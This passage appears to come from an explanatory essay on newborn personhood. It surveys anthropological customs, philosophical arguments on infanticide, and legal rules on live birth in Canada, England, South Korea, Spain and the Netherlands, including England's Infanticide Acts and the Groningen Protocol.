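He also reads too much into the fact that women have another child sooner if a baby dies than if the baby lives. He offers this as an example of families turning their attention to the next child. But breastfeeding tends to delay the return of fertility, and a woman whose baby has died stops breastfeeding, so the gap between births would shrink even if she thought only of the child she had lost.

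Researchers also use the word "person" to translate many different ideas, which causes confusion. The Murngin, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, use the same word for a fetus and a newborn until the baby begins to smile, at three to six weeks. We can't infer from this that they think she hasn't fully been born, just as we can't infer what English speakers think about abortion from the fact that they often call both a fetus and a newborn "the baby". The Wari' regard even a grown warrior as unfinished, and believe that an adult can lose some of his personhood.

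Einarsdóttir separates three things that a newborn may lack: humanness, personhood and membership of society. A baby might need a recognised father to become a member, or a human soul to count as human. The consequences of lacking one vary from special handling to death. Lancy's survey is good evidence that many societies have withheld at least one of these from newborns, but much weaker evidence of how most parents felt or how many societies would have let them kill a baby.

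### What customs can tell us about right and wrong

Parents in a modern hospital usually expect a baby to have their love, the community's recognition and protection from killing all at once. Elsewhere these can come separately. A mother in Ng'ombe may love and mourn a baby who has not yet joined the living. Josselin's son had a name and the protection of the law, but his death hurt Josselin less than his daughter's did. For the Netsilik, recognition and protection came together on the day of naming, but we cannot infer from that rule how a woman felt if she gave up her baby on the third day.

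If someone says that a newborn is "not yet a person" in a particular society, we need to ask what that status allows or requires people there to do. They might only have to wait a week before holding a party, or they might have to call in a diviner or keep strangers out of the house. The delay threatens the baby's life only in the few places where people are allowed to kill her before she counts as a person.

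Both sides in the philosophical debate have appealed to what other societies believe. Singer points out that many societies have practised infanticide, and the Netsilik and Korowai cases support him to the extent that they show people living with it without thinking it wicked. Given these cases, the belief that infanticide is wrong also looks less stable across cultures than McMahan suggests, at least for the first days of life.

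Singer's opponents can reply that the exceptions often depend on a claim about what the baby is. The Korowai say that a newborn is not human, which suggests that they think killing her would be harder to justify if she were. Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts. The Songye treat a child with hydrocephaly differently because they believe she has met a sorcerer. If that belief is false, their reason fails even by their own standards.

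We cannot refute the Tapirapé limit of three children in this way, because a person could accept it without believing anything false about babies. The Tapirapé thought that a fourth child would go hungry, and they may have been right. Whether that justified burying her depends on how strong a claim a newborn has to food that her brothers and sisters also need, and we cannot settle that by counting the societies that agreed.

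Members of a society can also question its customs. In Biombo, people accept that experts may judge whether a baby is human, but they argue about whether the experts have judged a particular baby correctly. They would have nothing to argue about if they thought the judgement itself determined whether the baby was human.

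## When does the law treat a child as a person?

Under the law of nearly every country, the two-day-old girl became a legal person when she was born alive, even though her parents have not yet chosen a name. She can own property and inherit from her grandmother, and anyone who deliberately kills her commits a homicide. Germany's civil code opens with the rule that a human being's capacity to hold rights begins when birth is complete.

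The rule does not depend on what a baby can feel or think, so a judge does not have to ask whether the baby is conscious or will ever recognise herself in a mirror. A baby with severe brain damage has the same legal personality as a healthy one.

Many legal systems also set aside an inheritance for an unborn child, who receives it only if born alive. If the girl's father had died a month before she was born, she would still have inherited from him. The estate would have passed to his other heirs, as if she had never existed, if she had been stillborn.

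### What counts as being born alive?

Under section 223 of the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a child becomes a human being for the purposes of criminal law once it has completely left its mother's body "in a living state". This applies even if the child has not breathed, has no circulation independent of its mother's, or is still attached to the umbilical cord. Without these clarifications, someone who smothered a baby before its first breath might argue that he had not killed a human being.

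The section sets no minimum weight or length of pregnancy, so a baby born alive at 23 weeks has the same legal status as one born at 40. It does not define "a living state", so courts rely on medical evidence such as a heartbeat.

A baby who is only partly born is not yet a human being under this definition, so Canada has a separate offence of killing a child in the act of birth, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

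Injuries before birth can lead to a homicide charge. Suppose a man stabs a pregnant woman and wounds the fetus. If doctors deliver the baby alive and she dies of the wound an hour later, he has committed homicide. If she dies in the womb, he has committed a serious crime against her mother, but not homicide.

South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in 2019 that the criminal ban on abortion was unconstitutional, and the National Assembly has not passed a new law to replace it. In June 2024 a woman called Kwon posted a video about her late-pregnancy abortion, which went viral. Prosecutors charged the hospital's director and the surgeon with delivering the fetus and then killing it. The charge depended on the killing having happened after delivery. JURIST's *South Korea urged to extend protections for women after appeal decision* (2026) reports that an appeal court reduced their sentences but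 did not overturn them.

A legal rule has to be usable, and birth is a usable line, though some philosophers think it is arbitrary. A midwife can see when a birth happens and record the time, whereas nobody can say on which day a child acquired a sense of herself. Warren argued that birth also marks the point at which others can protect the baby without acting on her mother's body.

### A treaty that leaves the beginning open

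The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) has been accepted by every UN member except the United States. Article 1 defines a child as a human being below the age of 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. The article does not say when childhood begins.

The drafters deliberately left out when childhood begins. An early draft counted it from the moment of birth, but some governments objected because their laws protected the fetus. Others would not accept a treaty that restricted abortion. The drafters removed the reference to birth, and governments then interpreted the article differently. Britain declared that it would apply the Convention only after a live birth, while Argentina declared that childhood begins at conception.

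Article 7 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to register a child immediately after birth and gives the child a right to a name from birth. The drafters could agree on this because no government disputed that a newborn is a child.

Registration records that a child exists, but it does not make her a legal person. Killing an unregistered baby is still homicide. But an unregistered child may be unable to use her rights, because she has no document to prove her age or nationality and officials may not know she exists. In its December 2024 report, *The Right Start in Life*, UNICEF estimated that about 150 million children under five, more than a fifth of the world's total, were unregistered. About 50 million more were registered but had no birth certificate.

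### Older thresholds

Until 2011, Spain's civil code treated a baby as born only if she had a "human form" and lived for 24 hours after leaving her mother's body. The 24-hour rule mattered mainly for inheritance. Suppose a mother died in childbirth and her baby died 20 hours later. If the baby had counted as born, she would have inherited from her mother, and her own heir, usually her father, would have inherited from her. Under the rule, the mother's property went to the mother's other heirs.

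The rule applied only to civil matters, so it did not permit killing a baby on her first day. Spain dropped the rule in a 2011 law on the civil registry. Under article 30 of the civil code, a baby now gains legal personality at live birth, once she has completely left her mother's body.

Jewish law also uses different thresholds for different purposes. According to the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, someone who kills a one-day-old baby is guilty of a capital crime. Yet relatives traditionally do not observe the formal mourning rites for a baby who dies within 30 days. The medieval scholar Maimonides explains in his code of Jewish law that a baby who dies so early may have been born too undeveloped to survive, and that living for 30 days removes the doubt. If the family is certain that the pregnancy lasted its full nine months, they mourn even a baby who dies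 on the day she is born.

The same doubt affects the punishment for killing a premature baby. Maimonides exempts the killer from execution if the baby had not yet lived 30 days, though he still forbids the killing. The 30 days are therefore a test of whether the baby could survive, unlike the month that Singer once proposed waiting before granting a baby the full legal right to life.

Roman law attached some consequences to a child's first birthday. An early third-century text attributed to the jurist Ulpian allows no formal mourning for a child under one, and only a reduced form for a child under three. These rules governed public mourning, so they do not show how parents felt.

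Another Roman rule made a one-year-old child the key to her parents' citizenship. A slave who was freed before the age of 30 usually became a "Latin", a free person with fewer rights than a citizen. In his *Institutes*, a second-century textbook, the jurist Gaius describes one way for such a man to become a citizen:

1. He married a Roman citizen or another Latin in front of at least seven adult citizens as witnesses.
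2. The couple had a child, who lived to the age of one.
3. He went to a magistrate and proved both facts.

The magistrate could then declare him a citizen, along with his wife and child if they were not citizens already. The child's survival to her birthday was evidence that her parents had founded a family. It did not make her a person, and she was already free before it.

Roman fathers had long been able to abandon unwanted newborns, and the emperors did not make killing an infant a capital crime until 374.

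The Salic law, a Frankish code from the early sixth century, comes closer to setting a lower payment for killing a newborn. Someone who killed a free man had to pay 200 solidi (gold coins), mostly to the victim's relatives. The payment was 100 solidi for killing a baby in the womb or within nine nights of birth, before she had a name. A few societies in Lancy's survey also tied a baby's protection to her naming.

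But the payment for a boy under 12 was 600 solidi, three times the payment for a grown man. It was also 600 for a woman of childbearing age, and 200 for an older woman. The Franks seem to have set these sums by what the family had lost and how easily the victim could be attacked, rather than by how much of a person they thought the victim was. Even so, the payment for a baby without a name was the lowest in this list.

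### Why England has a separate crime of infanticide

In England and Wales, a mother who kills her baby can be guilty of infanticide instead of murder. Parliament created the offence because of what was happening in murder trials, so it does not necessarily show that the law regards a baby's life as less valuable.

Before 1922, a woman convicted of murdering her baby faced a mandatory death sentence. Many of the accused were young, unmarried and poor, and had given birth alone and in secret. Juries were reluctant to convict them, and some found a woman guilty only of concealing a birth, a much less serious crime. When a jury did convict a woman of murder, the judge put on a black cap and sentenced her to death, though everyone in court, except perhaps the woman, knew the government would spare her.

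The Infanticide Act of 1922 allowed a jury to convict a woman of infanticide if she had killed her "newly-born" child while the balance of her mind was disturbed because she had not fully recovered from giving birth. A judge could then sentence her as if for manslaughter. Hansard (1922), the official record of Parliament's debates, shows that the Commons accepted this wording after very little discussion. One member complained that the lawyers in the House of Lords had turned five lines into four long subsections without changing the idea.

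The lawyers had not defined "newly-born", and this soon caused trouble. Viscount Dawson, a doctor, described one case to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1938). A happily married woman had cut her three-week-old baby's throat and wounded her own. The judge believed an earlier decision prevented him from treating a baby of that age as newly born, so he had to try her for murder. He then suggested the jury could find her not guilty because she was ill, and they did.

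Dawson's bill became the *Infanticide Act 1938*, which is still in force. It replaced "newly-born" with "under the age of twelve months" and added lactation as a possible cause of the mother's mental disturbance.

He chose a year because mental illness after childbirth rarely lasted longer. Some influential people had asked him for a longer limit, but he worried that it would help women who simply wanted to be rid of a child. Lord Atkin, a judge, feared that going beyond 12 months might put infants in danger, and he warned against any suggestion that murdering an infant was less serious than murdering anyone else. The limit was therefore based on how long mothers took to recover, not on what a baby can do at one year old.

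The law fits this explanation. A father, nurse or stranger who kills a three-month-old baby can be guilty of murder. So can the baby's mother, if her mind was not disturbed in the way the Act requires. If Parliament had thought that a baby's life was worth less, the lighter offence would have been open to everyone who killed one. Infanticide is also still a homicide, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

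### What the critics say

Some critics still think the Act undermines the value of infants' lives. They can point out that the mother's state of mind does not fully explain the law, because a woman who kills her baby and her three-year-old son during the same illness can rely on the Act for the baby but not for the boy. Brennan and Milne (2025), legal scholars who defend the law in *The Need for Judicial Interpretation of the Infanticide Act 1938*, report that other countries set different age limits. The limit is two years in the Australian state of Victoria. New Zealand's law covers children under ten and can apply when the mother kills a child other than her baby.

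Brennan and Milne reply that a conviction for infanticide has never meant that killing a baby is acceptable. They also argue that the 1922 Act was partly meant to ensure that such killings were treated more seriously, because many women had been escaping homicide convictions altogether. This is a good answer to the claim that Parliament thought babies mattered less, but it does not explain the 12-month limit in the case of the three-year-old, which seems to be a drawback of having a clear rule.

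Other critics object that the Act excludes fathers and adoptive parents, who can also break down under the strain of caring for a baby. Some feminist scholars think it treats women as if their hormones made them mad, and so hides the poverty, fear and abuse behind many of these deaths. Brennan and Milne share the concern about social causes but think the Act already allows for them. They think a "disturbed" mind need not be a mentally ill one, and that Parliament in 1922 was thinking of women who were desperate and ashamed. In 2016, Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view of the word "disturbed" in Canada's infanticide law.

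English courts have recently seemed less willing to accept this. Paris Mayo was 15 when she gave birth alone and killed her newborn son. The judge accepted that she had been under acute stress, but the jury convicted her of murder, and she must serve at least 12 years. Brennan and Milne think she is just the kind of girl the 1922 Act was meant to help. They find that women who have successfully argued infanticide in the past 15 years have mostly killed older babies and had a diagnosed mental illness.

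The Act can also fail a mother who is too ill or distressed to admit what she did, because doctors then struggle to assess her state of mind when she did it. The Court of Appeal called the law on infanticide "unsatisfactory and outdated" in a judgment quoted in a review published by Doughty Street Chambers.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing all homicide offences. In June 2026 it provisionally proposed keeping infanticide both as an offence and as a defence to murder or manslaughter. Its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) gives the mother's vulnerability as the reason. It adds that the main alternative, the defence of diminished responsibility, requires a recognised medical condition, which many of these mothers do not have.

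The public consultation closed on 30 September 2026. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide*, a paper on defences should follow in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028. The wording of the Act, including the reference to lactation, could still change, and the government will decide whether to adopt any recommendations.

### South Korea's unregistered babies

South Korea used to have a lighter penalty for killing a newborn that did not require the mother's mind to be disturbed. Article 251 of its criminal code set a maximum of ten years in prison for a parent who killed a baby during or just after birth to hide the shame, for fear of being unable to raise the child, or for a similar reason. Murder could bring a life sentence or death.

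In 2023 government auditors compared hospital records with the register of births and found 2,236 unregistered children born in hospitals and clinics between 2015 and 2022. The auditors looked closely at 23 of them, and The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that three were dead. One mother in Suwon had killed two of them, in 2018 and 2019, and kept their bodies in a freezer. The Korea Times (2024) reports that her motive was apparently financial.

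The health ministry then tried to trace the rest. Human Rights Watch's *South Korea's Anonymous Birthing Bill Fails Women, Children* (2023) reports that, of 2,123 babies, the ministry found that 249 had died and 601 had been abandoned. Some newborns die of illness before their parents register them, so not all of the deaths were killings.

Within weeks, in July 2023, the National Assembly voted for tougher penalties (de Guzman, 2023, *Infanticide in South Korea*). On 9 February 2024, ordinary homicide law replaced the ten-year maximum sentence, according to Jeong in *Gender and healthcare issues related to the Protected Birth Act in Korea*. Killing a newborn is no longer a lesser crime in itself, but a judge can still take a mother's circumstances into account when sentencing her.

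South Korea also stopped relying on parents to report births. Daum's *Birth registration bill passed with overwhelming support* explains the new procedure:

1. The hospital notifies the local government of a birth within two weeks, through the agency that reviews health insurance claims.
2. If the parents have not registered the baby within a month, officials remind them to do so within seven days.
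3. If they still do nothing, the authorities can register the baby themselves.

This system began on 19 July 2024. It might lead a woman who wants to hide her pregnancy to avoid hospitals and give birth alone, which is dangerous for her and the baby. To prevent this, the government introduced "protected birth" on the same day, allowing women to give birth in hospital under a pseudonym. *Revisiting France's Anonymous Birth System* (An, 2025) reports that 107 women chose it in its first year.

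Automatic registration makes it harder for a baby to disappear, but it misses babies born outside medical facilities. The South China Morning Post's *South Korea amends 'ghost babies' law* reports that the system also excludes foreign children, although Human Rights Watch counted about 4,000 unregistered children of non-Korean mothers. Human Rights Watch adds that the reforms do little about poverty and the stigma of single motherhood, which lead some women to hide a birth. Jeong similarly thinks protected birth reinforces the idea that pregnancy outside marriage is shameful.

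### The Groningen Protocol

In a few cases, Dutch doctors have deliberately ended a newborn's life without being punished. In the 1990s, courts declined to punish two doctors who had given lethal drugs to babies with very severe conditions, accepting that the doctors could not both preserve life and relieve suffering. Doctors at the university hospital in Groningen then worked with local prosecutors to set out when such an act might be acceptable. Eduard Verhagen and Pieter Sauer published these criteria, known as the Groningen Protocol, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2005.

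The Protocol is mainly for babies who could survive without intensive care but have a hopeless prognosis and are suffering unbearably. It has five requirements:

- The diagnosis and prognosis must be certain.
- The baby must be suffering hopelessly and unbearably.
- At least one independent doctor must confirm both of these.
- Both parents must give informed consent.
- The doctors must carry out the procedure according to accepted medical standards.

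Doctors must also report the death so that the authorities can review it. The Protocol set out for doctors what prosecutors would look for when deciding whether to bring charges, but it did not legalise the killing of newborns.

These criteria are based on suffering, not personhood, and none of them mentions self-awareness. The Protocol would not allow the parents of the healthy two-day-old girl to have her killed, however little they wanted her, but Giubilini and Minerva's argument would. Since February 2024, the Netherlands has also extended a similar approach to terminally ill children aged one to 11. Many of these children can talk about themselves and their futures, so a lack of self-awareness cannot be the reason for letting a doctor end their lives.

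Someone who thinks newborns have a full right to life can therefore support the Protocol. Manninen, who argues that healthy newborns should live, defended it in 2006 as a merciful response to suffering that doctors cannot relieve.

Dutch law normally requires an adult to request euthanasia, either at the time or in advance, but a baby cannot make such a request. There is no equivalent of the newborn protocol for adults who have never been able to make one, so a critic may suspect that newborns receive less protection. Defenders can answer that parents already make every other medical decision for a baby, including whether to stop treatment. Killing her, however, is a more serious decision to make on her behalf.

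Doctors may also misjudge a newborn's suffering in practice. Verhagen and Sauer found 22 earlier cases that doctors had reported to the authorities, all involving severe spina bifida. Rob de Jong, a Dutch neurosurgeon who treated babies with the condition, argued in 2008 that such babies were not suffering unbearably and that doctors could treat their pain. If he was right, some of the babies in the 22 cases did not meet the Protocol's test. Harriet McBryde Johnson had warned of the same kind of misjudgement in her debates with Singer.
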